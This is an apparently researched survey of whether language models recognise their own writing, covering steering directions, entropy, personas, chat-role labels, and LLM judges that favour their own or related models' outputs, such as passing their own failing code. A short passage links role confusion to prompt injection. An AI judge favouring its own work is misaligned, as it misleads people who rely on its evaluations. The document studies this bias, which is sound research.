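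| Kind of text | Aligned model | Aligned model, text only | Base model | Own text has lower perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 57.2 | 53.2 | 50.0 | 80 |
| BBC one-sentence summaries | 61.0 | 40.6 | 50.3 | 54 |
| Wikipedia summaries and extracts | 52.3 | 52.2 | 49.5 | 64 |
| Continued documents | 65.8 | 65.6 | 48.5 | 99 |

On the continued documents, always picking the text with the lower perplexity would be right 99% of the time, but the model was right 66% of the time. Its answers also had almost no correlation with perplexity when the other text was human, so the model didn't use this nearly perfect clue.

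Removing the article and the instructions (the text-only column) made no difference to accuracy on the continued documents, which ran to about 400 tokens, but accuracy on the BBC summaries fell below chance. A single sentence of news apparently contains too little style to judge without the article it summarises.

Perplexity depends on this context even more. *LLM Self-Recognition* tested four small models on BBC summaries of one or two sentences, again with human summaries as the comparison. Perplexity alone gave an AUROC of at least 97% for every model with the prompt, but between 32% and 52% without it. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations stayed above 98% without the prompt. But it only had to separate one model's summaries from human ones, so it may have learned to recognise aligned writing in general.

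The same doubt applies to Llama. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the aligned model learned during its later training what its own answers look like, and that the base model failed because it lacked that experience. Their results fit at least as well with the weaker conclusion that the aligned model learned what an assistant's answers look like. Both explanations predict that it will outperform the base model and distinguish its own text from human text. Only the first predicts that it will also distinguish its text from that of other aligned models, and it mostly failed to do so when the texts were the same length. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that similar alignment training makes such models easy to tell from people and hard to tell from one another. The shared trace of this training also lets one reward model flag text from several companies' models.

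The base model's failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody has trained a base model to treat "you" as referring to itself, so it may have failed partly because of how the question was worded.

Results for computer code are similar. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), the widest gap between how often a model recognised its own programs and how often it mistook other models' programs for its own was Grok's on one benchmark, where it labelled 89% of the former and 72% of the latter as its own. A model with these rates mostly attributes model-written code to itself, whichever model wrote it.

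Perceived quality is another clue that isn't specific to one model. St. Amand and colleagues repeated their paired test, asking models which text was better instead of which was their own. Models that preferred their own text more often also recognised it more often. Depending on the kind of text, one rate accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other. The newer and larger models they tested did better against other models than Llama 3 8B did, but text length may explain some of that.

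### An internal direction that controls the answer

A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to a model's activations that researchers can add, subtract or remove while the model runs. Ackerman and Panickssery looked for one connected with authorship. They took 290 pairs of texts that Llama had judged correctly, averaged the difference between its activations for its own texts and for the human ones, and removed the parts that only reflected answering "yes", "A" or "I".

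Adding the resulting direction in the middle layers made the model claim to have written every text, including the human ones, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any of them. When asked who had written a news passage about election lawsuits, the model normally suggested a journalist, but with the direction added it answered "I think that I wrote this!"

Removing the direction cut the share of texts the model claimed as its own from about half to under 30%, which is good evidence that the model normally uses it. Ackerman and Panickssery could also change the answer by adding the direction only while the model read the text, and not at the point where it answered.

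None of this made the model more accurate. The direction was slightly more active on the model's own texts than on human ones, and its activity correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with the answers. It acts more as a control on whether the model claims authorship than as a measure of the evidence.

The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, such as advice on regaining control of one's life and praise for people who donate socks. Angry forum comments and dense technical prose activated it least. This contrast separates a helpful assistant's writing from much of the text on the internet, but it wouldn't separate Llama's writing from Claude's.

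A model's activations can contain more information about authorship than its answers do. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three models with about 8 billion parameters one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. The models' average accuracies were between 39% and 49%. The researchers then collected last-layer activations for labelled examples of each model's own text and of text by others, and used them to predict whether the model had written a new text. When they edited the model's activations to make it give the predicted answer, average accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88% for the three models.

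A separate classifier trained on examples made the decision and the model only delivered it, so this isn't really the model recognising itself. But the results show that, even with direct access to a model's activations, its text can be much harder to tell from a similar model's than from a person's. For Qwen3-8B, the method was 99.5% accurate when the other texts were human and 94% when they came from ChatGPT, but only 66% when they came from a Llama model of similar size.

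### Confidence while reading its own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey looked for a sign of recognition that doesn't require asking the model anything. They measured entropy, the spread of a model's prediction for the next token, while it read different texts. Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. Chat replies and web pages also differ in subject and format, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote them.

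Their better test used five aligned models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and then read all five sets of answers, placed where its own reply would normally go. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If Llama's answers had simply been easier to predict, Qwen should also have had lower entropy on them than on its own answers, but its entropy on them was higher.

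The effect depends on model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, but at about 70 billion, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 lower on a model's own text. A difference of 0.4 is like choosing among two-thirds as many equally likely tokens, and a difference of 0.1 is like choosing among 90% as many. These are averages over 20 questions, so they don't show how often the entropy of a single text would identify its author.

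The effect also depends on alignment. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had about the same entropy on the aligned version's answers as on other models' answers. G. and Lindsey also tested versions of OLMo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved after each stage of training. The base model showed no gap. After instruction tuning, the model was more confident on its own text, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Direct preference optimization extended the gap to text in a user's message and text outside any conversation, and training on checkable answers widened it further.

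This sequence doesn't fit well with Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation. The gap had already appeared, even though neither instruction tuning nor direct preference optimization, as used here, trained the model on text it was producing itself. Experience with its own output therefore doesn't seem necessary for this effect, though it might still be necessary for answering a question about authorship correctly.

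The likely mechanism is fairly simple. Surprise is minus the log-probability of the token that actually appears, so an unlikely token has a high surprise. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a text and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The result was close to a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here H is the entropy before the token, H′ is the entropy after it, S is the token's surprise, and a and β are constants fitted to the data. When a model writes by sampling from its own predictions, the average surprise equals the entropy, so the first term averages about zero. Another model's text contains more tokens the reader would not have chosen, which push S above H and raise the entropy. In a chat, β was also strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Outside a chat, β was close to zero.

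G. and Lindsey also found activations that track surprise, and changing them changed the entropy, which supports a causal link. However, this mechanism could work without the model representing who wrote the text. If a person happened to write exactly the words Llama would have chosen, Llama should become just as confident.

The signal therefore differs from an answer to "Did you write this?" It arises while the model reads, whether or not anyone asks, and becomes evidence of authorship only when a researcher compares it across texts or models. The model does not have to use it when answering, and Llama 3 8B did not use perplexity, a closely related clue.

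A further experiment tested whether explicit answers draw on it. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and describe it, but sometimes wrote the start of its reply themselves, such as "Haggis is". When asked whether somebody had written that start in advance, the model could often tell. They then replaced what the model had stored while reading the request with what it stores when asked to describe haggis, and the model accepted the inserted words as its own. Across five subjects, the probability of a correct "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four and 0.16 in the fifth.

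The part of this replacement related to surprise and entropy had no effect on its own, while the rest reproduced the full effect. The model seems to judge whether it wrote a reply by comparing the reply with what it had been about to generate.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for Claude. Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the internal pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations before the inserted word, Claude more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the word had no such effect.

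In both experiments, the model could compare the words with a stored intention from the same conversation. It has no such intention for an essay from outside the conversation, even one it wrote last week. So these results show that a model can recognise its own words in different ways, but they don't establish that it ignores surprise when judging an unfamiliar text.

### Which character the model is playing

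G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, showed Llama 3.1 70B one-sentence summaries, about 30 of each kind, and recorded the probability it assigned to having written them. The probability was between 0.85 and 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human summaries and for memorised text, such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did far worse on similar texts.

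Layout might partly explain how models tell their own summaries from human ones. Ackerman and Panickssery describe the human summaries in the CNN and Daily Mail collection as three or four short sentences or phrases. G. took articles from the same collection, and if G. also used the human summaries unaltered, a model that writes single-sentence summaries could rule them out by their layout.

Llama predicts the memorised texts, such as the Declaration of Independence, extremely easily, but it does not identify them as its own writing. Low entropy is therefore not enough for self-recognition.

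Llama also labelled two other kinds of summary as its own, one of them from its base model, about as confidently as the summaries it had written. The base model result doesn't fit well with the idea that Llama simply recognises aligned writing, although a base model has little room to differ from an aligned one in a single-sentence summary. G. suggests that Llama recognised both kinds as something it could have produced.

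G. calls the other kind "instruct-off-policy" and doesn't define it. *From Simulation to Enaction* uses "off-policy" for any text the model didn't produce in that context, including other models' answers. If the condition contains summaries by other aligned models, then Llama labelled those as its own as readily as the ones it wrote, much as the length-matched tests would predict. But that would be hard to reconcile with G.'s statement that Llama can tell its text from that of other language models with very high accuracy. The summaries might instead be Llama's own, written under different conditions, in which case it labelled them correctly. Until we know which model wrote them, the result can't settle whether Llama recognises itself or aligned models in general.

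The main experiment varied the persona that Llama was playing. G. gave it 22 personas, using prompts such as "You are a pirate" and "You are a librarian", and had each persona summarise 30 news articles. Each persona and the default assistant (Llama without a persona) then judged the summaries by all 22.

The default assistant assigned a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to having written the pirate's, although the same model wrote both. Each persona gave its own summaries a higher probability than any other persona gave them, with an average of 0.78. Recognition therefore depends more on a text's voice than on which model wrote it. If a student asks Llama for an essay in an unusual voice, Llama is likely to classify the essay as not its own.

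However, the claims were not symmetrical. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. If the claims depended only on how similar the two voices are, the two probabilities would be equal.

G. proposes that the model carries out something like a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two explanations predict the same evidence. A persona e that reads a text x would compare two hypotheses, that it wrote the text itself or that the default assistant did:

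log-likelihood ratio = log q_e(x) − log q_assistant(x)

Here q_e(x) is the probability the model assigns to text x when playing persona e, and q_assistant(x) is the probability it assigns by default. Suppose a text is four times as probable under the pirate persona as under the assistant. If both were equally likely authors beforehand, the probability that the pirate wrote it is now 80%. The comparison is always with the assistant, even if a dragon wrote the text, because the model has no instruction to play the dragon. This could produce the asymmetry, since the ratio of the pirate's probability to the assistant's on the dragon's text may differ from the ratio of the dragon's to the assistant's on the pirate's text.

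The evidence for this comes from correlations with entropy, which G. uses as a stand-in for likelihood. For the default assistant, G. computed the difference between the assistant's entropy on a persona's text and the persona's own entropy on it:

ΔH = H_assistant(text by p) − H_p(text by p)

Across the 22 personas, this difference correlated at −0.81 with the assistant's claims. The assistant rejected the texts that were much harder for it to predict than for the persona that wrote them. The distance between the assistant's and the persona's activations predicted the claims slightly better, with a correlation of −0.88.

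When another persona was the judge and took the assistant's place in the formula, the formula worked only for personas close to the assistant, such as the professor and the librarian. For distinctive personas such as the pirate, a better predictor was how much lower the persona's entropy on the text was than the assistant's. G. then replaced the assistant in this comparison with each of the 22 personas. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the assistant was among the three best reference points. This is compatible with *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which found that role-played personas kept the assistant's core internal features, while characters in a story did not.

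The theory is weakest in the case that matters most for attribution. People who ask a chatbot about an essay normally ask the default assistant, which can't usefully compare itself with itself. G. tried other reference points, including the base model, for the assistant and the personas closest to it, but none worked consistently. The theory therefore doesn't specify which alternative author the model considers when an ordinary user asks.

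Its predictions are also fairly imprecise. G. held out one judge at a time, used the others to choose a predictor, and predicted the held-out judge's claims. The predicted and actual values had an average correlation of 0.47. Entropy is also an imperfect substitute for likelihood because it ignores which word actually followed.

G. also tried to change the model's answers directly, and the results make it even harder to say what the model relies on. Pushing activations throughout the prompt along a direction linked to entropy moved the model from claiming nearly every summary as its own to rejecting nearly every one. When G. changed only the activations for the summary itself, the model never began claiming human summaries, and it claimed its own less often whichever way G. pushed. Changing only the text before the summary raised its claims to human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71.

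If the model judged a summary by its confidence while reading it, lowering the entropy during reading should have made it claim authorship more often. G. suggests that the relevant quantity is a running average over the preceding context. These changes may also have made the model claim or deny authorship in general, as the direction in the smaller Llama did.

Llama 3.1 70B can also identify famous human authors from short passages, and G. found that this used some of the same layers and token positions as recognising its own text. Self-recognition may therefore be part of a general ability to recognise authors. All of this evidence comes from one model reading single sentences, and G. calls the explanation speculative.

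### Recognition by position in a conversation

A model in a chat can track who wrote what in a simpler way, because the software labels every message as coming from the user, the assistant or the system (the developer's instructions). *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes mechanisms that use a message's style and meaning from those that use the tokens around it. A model could correctly identify the author through either kind of mechanism.

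Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, isolated the effect of the label. They wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions and placed each one in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. The wording was identical in all three, so style could not distinguish them. The models had written none of the descriptions, including those labelled as theirs.

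They tested 25 open models from 14 developers. To see whether a model internally marks the assistant's messages, they measured the distances between its activations for the three versions:

R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

If the distance between the user and system versions is 1 and the assistant version is 4 away from each, R is 0.25. A low R means the assistant version differs much more from the other two than they differ from each other. The researchers computed the same ratio for the other two roles, and counted a layer as marking the assistant's messages if the assistant had the lowest ratio for at least 80% of the texts set aside for testing. Thirteen models had such a layer beyond the first third of the network.

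They then asked each model who had written the message. Seven models answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for the others, and all seven were among the 13 with the internal mark. If the two properties were unrelated, this would happen about 0.4% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for the assistant's messages and at most 0.07 for the rest. Others among the seven showed much smaller differences. EXAONE 4.0.1 32B, for example, answered "you" for 24% of the assistant's messages and 5% of the user's.

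Li and colleagues next replaced part of the activations for an assistant message with the values from the user version of the same text. The rate of "you" answers fell to 7% or less in every model they edited. The reverse change made models claim user messages, though the size of the effect varied widely. After either edit, the models could still repeat a number from the message and multiply, so the edits had not simply damaged their ability to read or calculate.

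The mark also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, a message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number. A model that treats the message as its own should wait for a guess, while one that treats it as the user's should guess the number. In models that could play the game reliably, the edits sometimes changed the model's role, and only in the direction the researchers had predicted.

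Some of this recognition depends on formatting. The software for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty space for reasoning to the assistant's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues left it out, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10 if the model answered immediately. If the model reasoned first, it still answered "you" 63% of the time. The two tokens that the gpt-oss models add to assistant messages had less effect.

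Recognising its own words by their position in a conversation is useful to a model, because if it confuses them with a user's, it may follow instructions it should ignore. But a model can't use position to tell who wrote an essay. When a teacher pastes an essay into a chat, it is labelled as a user message whether a pupil, Claude or Llama wrote it.

A text's position in the conversation can also hide differences in style. St. Amand and colleagues typically found lower accuracy when both candidate texts carried the assistant's label than when both appeared in a user message. When label and style conflict, style can be the stronger clue. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models' internal activations still identified 85% to 98% of assistant-style text as the assistant's when it was labelled as tool output.

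## Whether a judge's preference for its own text reveals the author

Asking a model whether it wrote a text works poorly, partly because many models deny having written almost anything. Asking it to rate the text avoids that problem because the request doesn't mention authorship. Several studies have found that some models, when used as judges, rate their own text too highly. An investigator could therefore ask ten models to rate an anonymous essay and suspect whichever one rated it unusually high. The main studies of judges examine the size and causes of this favouritism, but none uses it to identify an author.

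### What one judgement is worth

A high score may only mean that the text is good, so the useful comparison is with other judges reading the same text. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, needed this comparison because their judges assessed feedback written by smaller models from the same families. They define a win rate as wins plus half of ties, divided by the number of comparisons. Their measure of favouritism, which can be called excess preference, is a difference between win rates:

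excess preference = win rate from the author's own judge − average win rate from the other judges

Suppose Claude, acting as a judge, picks Claude's answers in 60 of 100 comparisons, while other judges pick the same answers 52% of the time. The excess preference is 8 points, but a 60% win rate over 100 comparisons has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 points, even ignoring any error in the 52%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. It would take about 150 comparisons for an 8-point gap to equal two standard errors.

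A single text gives much weaker evidence of its author. Even if the 8-point difference is real, Claude picks its own text 60% of the time and equally good text by others 52% of the time, so one pick multiplies the odds that Claude wrote the text by only 1.15. With ten equally likely candidates, the probability rises from 10% to 11%. Comparing the same essay with a hundred others would help less than it seems to, because every comparison would depend on that essay's features.

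Stahl and colleagues report even smaller figures. Gemma's excess preference was 3.8 points and Llama's was 2.6, while Qwen's was −2.8, meaning that Qwen rated its relative's feedback lower than the other judges did. An investigator who attributed each model's feedback to the judge with the highest relative preference would identify Gemma correctly and Llama only narrowly, by 2.6 points to Qwen's 2.4, but would wrongly attribute Qwen's feedback to Llama. These figures are averages over hundreds of stories, so attributing a single piece of feedback would be much less reliable.

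With only two judges, the measure can't show which of them is biased. If Claude prefers Claude's answers to GPT's 60% of the time and GPT prefers its own 50% of the time, the excess is 10 points for both. Panickssery and colleagues used the same arithmetic when they noted that any two judges' preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. Differences in taste could also produce that result. A model that rates lists highly probably also writes lists, so it would prefer its own answers without favoring them for being its own.

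### Whether judges favour text they recognise

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They tested this on versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to recognise their own summaries, asking each which of two summaries was better. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear. This relationship held when the training and test articles came from different news collections.

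Causation could run the other way if fine-tuning had improved a model's summaries and the model identified them by their quality. To test this, the researchers had judges compare summaries from the fine-tuned models with summaries from the originals. When the researchers excluded models that had broken down and wrote only the characters "1" and "2", the judges preferred the fine-tuned models' summaries 46% of the time on average.

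Fine-tuning of any kind might also change a model's preferences. To check, the researchers trained other copies to choose summaries by length, number of vowels or reading difficulty, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. These copies showed roughly the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the rest.

The recognition question and the quality question both showed two summaries and asked for a choice, so a model that had learned to pick a particular style for one question might carry the habit over to the other. The controls can't rule this out, because none of them taught a model to pick text by its author. Panickssery and colleagues say that a correlation doesn't prove the causal claim.

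Their results for individual pairs of summaries add to this doubt. They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare a model's confidence that a summary was its own with its confidence that the same summary was better. On one-sentence BBC summaries, GPT-3.5's correlation was 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.74 after training on 500 articles. But Llama 2's was already 0.73 before fine-tuning, when it could not tell its own summaries from other models' at all. A high correlation therefore doesn't require self-recognition. It would also appear if a model answered both questions by picking the summary it rated better, the pattern that Davidson and colleagues found.

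Panickssery and colleagues also told the judges which summary was their own, and sometimes swapped the labels. On the BBC summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own label. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, or for Llama 2. So an authorship label can change a judge's preference, but this doesn't show that judges identify the author when there is no label.

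Even if recognition causes the preference, a judge's rating would be an indirect way to identify the author. The rating would depend on the judge's ability to recognise its own text, which is weak for single texts, and on everything else that affects ratings.

### Whether judges favour text they find predictable

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) proposes that judges favour familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity. Models usually assign low perplexity to their own output, so they would favour it without recognising it as their own.

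One study first measured judges' bias toward their own answers by comparing their choices with human votes on 33,000 conversations from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. It calculated how often a judge agreed with people who preferred the judge's own answer, then subtracted how often it agreed with people who preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers and 42.5% of the votes against them. The difference of 52 points was the largest among eight judges. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 simply gave a list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

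The 52 points probably overstate the bias. People voted for GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so a fair share of the votes against it may have been mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer was truly better in 95% of pairs and people voted for the worse answer 8% of the time. People would then choose GPT-4's answer in 88% of pairs, as they did. A perfect judge would agree with more than 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 38% of the votes against it, which gives a measured bias of 62 points without any favouritism. The same effect would give negative values to models whose answers usually lose, and three of the eight judges did have negative values.

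The perplexity test is more convincing because it compares texts of similar predictability. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity and counted how often each judge picked the first answer. Most judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four of the six did so more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges picked their own answers about as often as other models' answers.

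This suggests that much of the apparent self-preference is a preference for predictable text, whoever wrote it. But the test left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain its perplexities. They also tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. However, the collection had no human votes on those models' own answers.

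If familiarity causes the preference, a high rating carries some information about the author. But an investigator who can run the model can measure perplexity directly, without the noise that a judgement of quality adds.

### How much of the preference is deserved

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated deserved from undeserved preference by using mathematics, general knowledge and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponent models, and saw each pair in both orders.

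Models that were better at a task also preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three tasks. Much of this preference was justified. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer in mathematics. On the other two tasks, the largest Qwen and Llama models were right between 81% and 89% of the time when they preferred their own answers.

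When Qwen2.5-72B's own mathematics answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time, compared with 55% across all pairs. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, but it need not involve favouritism. A model that misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it again when judging, and accept the same wrong answer from any model. Their measure does not compare how the judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats other models' wrong answers.

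Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality from the comparison. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, and a choice counted only if the model picked the same answer in both orders. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the model chose a given answer when it had written neither.

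Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. The table gives the extremes, in percent.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74 | 43 | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57 | 34 | +23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 42 | −23 |

Even the largest bias is weak evidence of authorship. When LongCat chooses a text, the odds that LongCat wrote it rise by a factor of about 1.7. With ten equally likely candidates, that would raise the probability from 10% to 16%. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses a text, that is evidence that another model wrote it. An investigator would therefore need to know the size and direction of each judge's bias in advance.

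The pairs may also have been less equal in quality than Yang and colleagues intended. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, about twice the margin that defined equal quality. Some of the measured bias could therefore reflect real differences in quality.

The bias also depends on how the researcher asks for the judgement. Yang and colleagues had the more biased judges choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

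### Preference when grading against a checklist

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, supply the comparison missing from Chen and colleagues' measure. Their judges didn't choose between answers. They checked one answer against one requirement at a time, such as whether a text contained no commas or a program passed a particular test. A computer could check these requirements exactly, so the researchers knew when a judge had passed an answer that should have failed. For each of 12 judges, they calculated a ratio:

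ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the judge is. On instruction following, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so. The effect was larger for code. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests it had failed itself and 1.9% of those that unrelated models had failed, a ratio of about 20.

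That result overstates the evidence of authorship, because models that program well make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to spot. It implies that if GPT-5 wrongly passed a failing program, the odds that GPT-5 had written it would rise about twentyfold, far more than in any of the earlier examples. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one comparably strong model had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model.

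The remaining figure is also less certain than the researchers' margins of error suggest, because they treat each test as independent. GPT-5 passed 94% of all tests, so its 337 failures probably came from a small number of the 177 programming problems, and one misunderstood problem could account for dozens of them. The method also works only on programs that an investigator already knows to be faulty, so it has no obvious equivalent for an essay.

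Pombal and colleagues also tested the competing explanations. The table gives the ratio for all judges combined under different conditions. The medical column covers a benchmark of health conversations, where the requirements were more subjective and a majority vote of five judges stood in for the correct answer.

| Texts compared | Instructions | Medical | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own texts the judge recognised | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
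| Own texts it did not recognise | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Shortest quarter of own texts | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter of own texts | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
| Quarter of all texts with lowest perplexity | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |

For code, self-preference appeared only when the judge had separately identified the program as its own. This agrees with Panickssery and colleagues but has the same weakness, because a judge that considers a program correct may be more likely both to pass it and to identify it as its own.

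Length also mattered for code, probably because mistakes are harder to find in long programs. The length figures include GPT-5, which has a very high ratio, while the recognition and perplexity figures cover only the nine judges with public weights, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

If familiarity explained self-preference, the ratio would be 1 among texts with similarly low perplexity. This was roughly true for the instructions and the medical conversations, where there was little self-preference to explain, but the ratio for code stayed at 1.48. The grading evidence therefore favours recognition and length over perplexity, but mainly because of the code results.

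Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for its own text varies with the task. The model was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, but Yang and colleagues found that it strongly favoured other models' answers to everyday questions. An investigator therefore could not assume that its bias on one kind of writing holds for another.

### What a label of authorship does

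In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge lists of story ingredients that the models had selected but not written, so the judges could not recognise a model's wording. Ten models each made 30 lists by choosing 20 items from a pool of 200 one-sentence ingredients, such as events and characters. The same ten models then rated all 300 lists on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence.

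The lists still contained some evidence of which model they came from. A simple classifier that compared each list with the most similar others identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own lists higher average scores. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's lists highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that accounted for how good each model's lists were and how harshly each judge scored. This left a self-preference of 0.18 points. Two judges had given nearly the same score to everything, and without them the effect was 0.003 points.

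However, an average near zero can hide opposite biases. In a version of the analysis that let each judge have its own bias, the judges differed substantially, with a standard deviation of about half a point. That fits Yang and colleagues' mixture of models that favour and disfavour their own answers. These judges had no common tendency to favour themselves, but individual judges may still be biased.

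The researchers then labeled each list as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The lists came in pairs, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had previously scored about the same. Labeling a list as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with the other label, while the true author made a difference of only 0.02. All ten judges scored lists higher when the lists were labeled as their own.

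Labels also affected ratings of 90 full-length research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The self-label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1.

Chae and colleagues consider these results more compatible with recognition than with familiarity, because a judge should find its own choices familiar even without a label. But this is a weak test of familiarity as Wataoka and colleagues define it, since every list used the same ready-made sentences in random order. The results matter more for attribution, because the classifier identified the author half the time for lists where the judges' scores, on average, showed no sign of who had made them. Telling a judge "you wrote this" can also raise the score it gives, whether or not the statement is true.

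*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg and colleagues, 2026), which Chae and colleagues cite, goes further, attributing almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answers are good. On a hard question, a judge may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which one is right. If that estimate holds generally, most apparent favouritism reveals little about the author.

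### Relatives and students of the judge

Whatever favouritism remains often extends to other models from the same developer. *Play Favorites* separates the two kinds of bias with a regression, using ratings of 5,364 answers by nine models. Human raters scored the same answers, which gives an independent measure of quality:

judge's score = judge's usual level + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + adjustment for the quality being rated + error

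For example, say β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and the judge's usual level is zero. If an answer has a human score of 0.5, the judge gives it 0.65 when it wrote the answer itself and 0.40 when an unrelated model wrote it. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive γ, older Claude models had a γ close to zero, and Llama 3 8B had a negative one. The GPT and Claude families also had a positive λ.

The regression handles differences in leniency better than a simple comparison with human votes, but it still depends on the human scores, and the raters' agreement beyond chance was low on average. Errors in their scores would make the regression understate the effect of real quality. For models that write unusually good answers, it would then count some of that quality as self-bias.

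Family bias can exceed self-preference. The table gives Pombal and colleagues' ratios for code, both for each judge's own failures and for those of other models in its family.

| Judge | Own code | Relatives' code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 1.2 |

GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's failures than towards its own, and Claude Haiku treated its own failures and Claude Sonnet's almost identically. Unusual leniency from one of these judges could at best identify the developer, OpenAI or Anthropic, and not the specific model. On the medical conversations, the smallest Gemma model overrated itself by 11 points out of 100 relative to its usual level, and it overrated the two larger Gemma models by 8 and 6 points.

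Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, extends a judge's bias to models outside its own family. According to Pombal and colleagues, *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges can favour text by models trained on data the judge generated. If a small company trained its model on GPT's answers, a high score from GPT might mean that the text came from that company's model, from GPT or from one of GPT's relatives. Outsiders often don't know whose outputs a model was trained on. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree through distillation or shared training data, and they say that how to measure this relatedness is an open question.

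## Naming the source with trained classifiers and likelihood comparison

Methods built for attribution, unlike a judge's rating, start from texts whose source is known. An investigator sends the same prompts to every candidate model and collects thousands of answers. They can then train a classifier to tell the models' answers apart, or work out which candidate was most likely to produce a new text.

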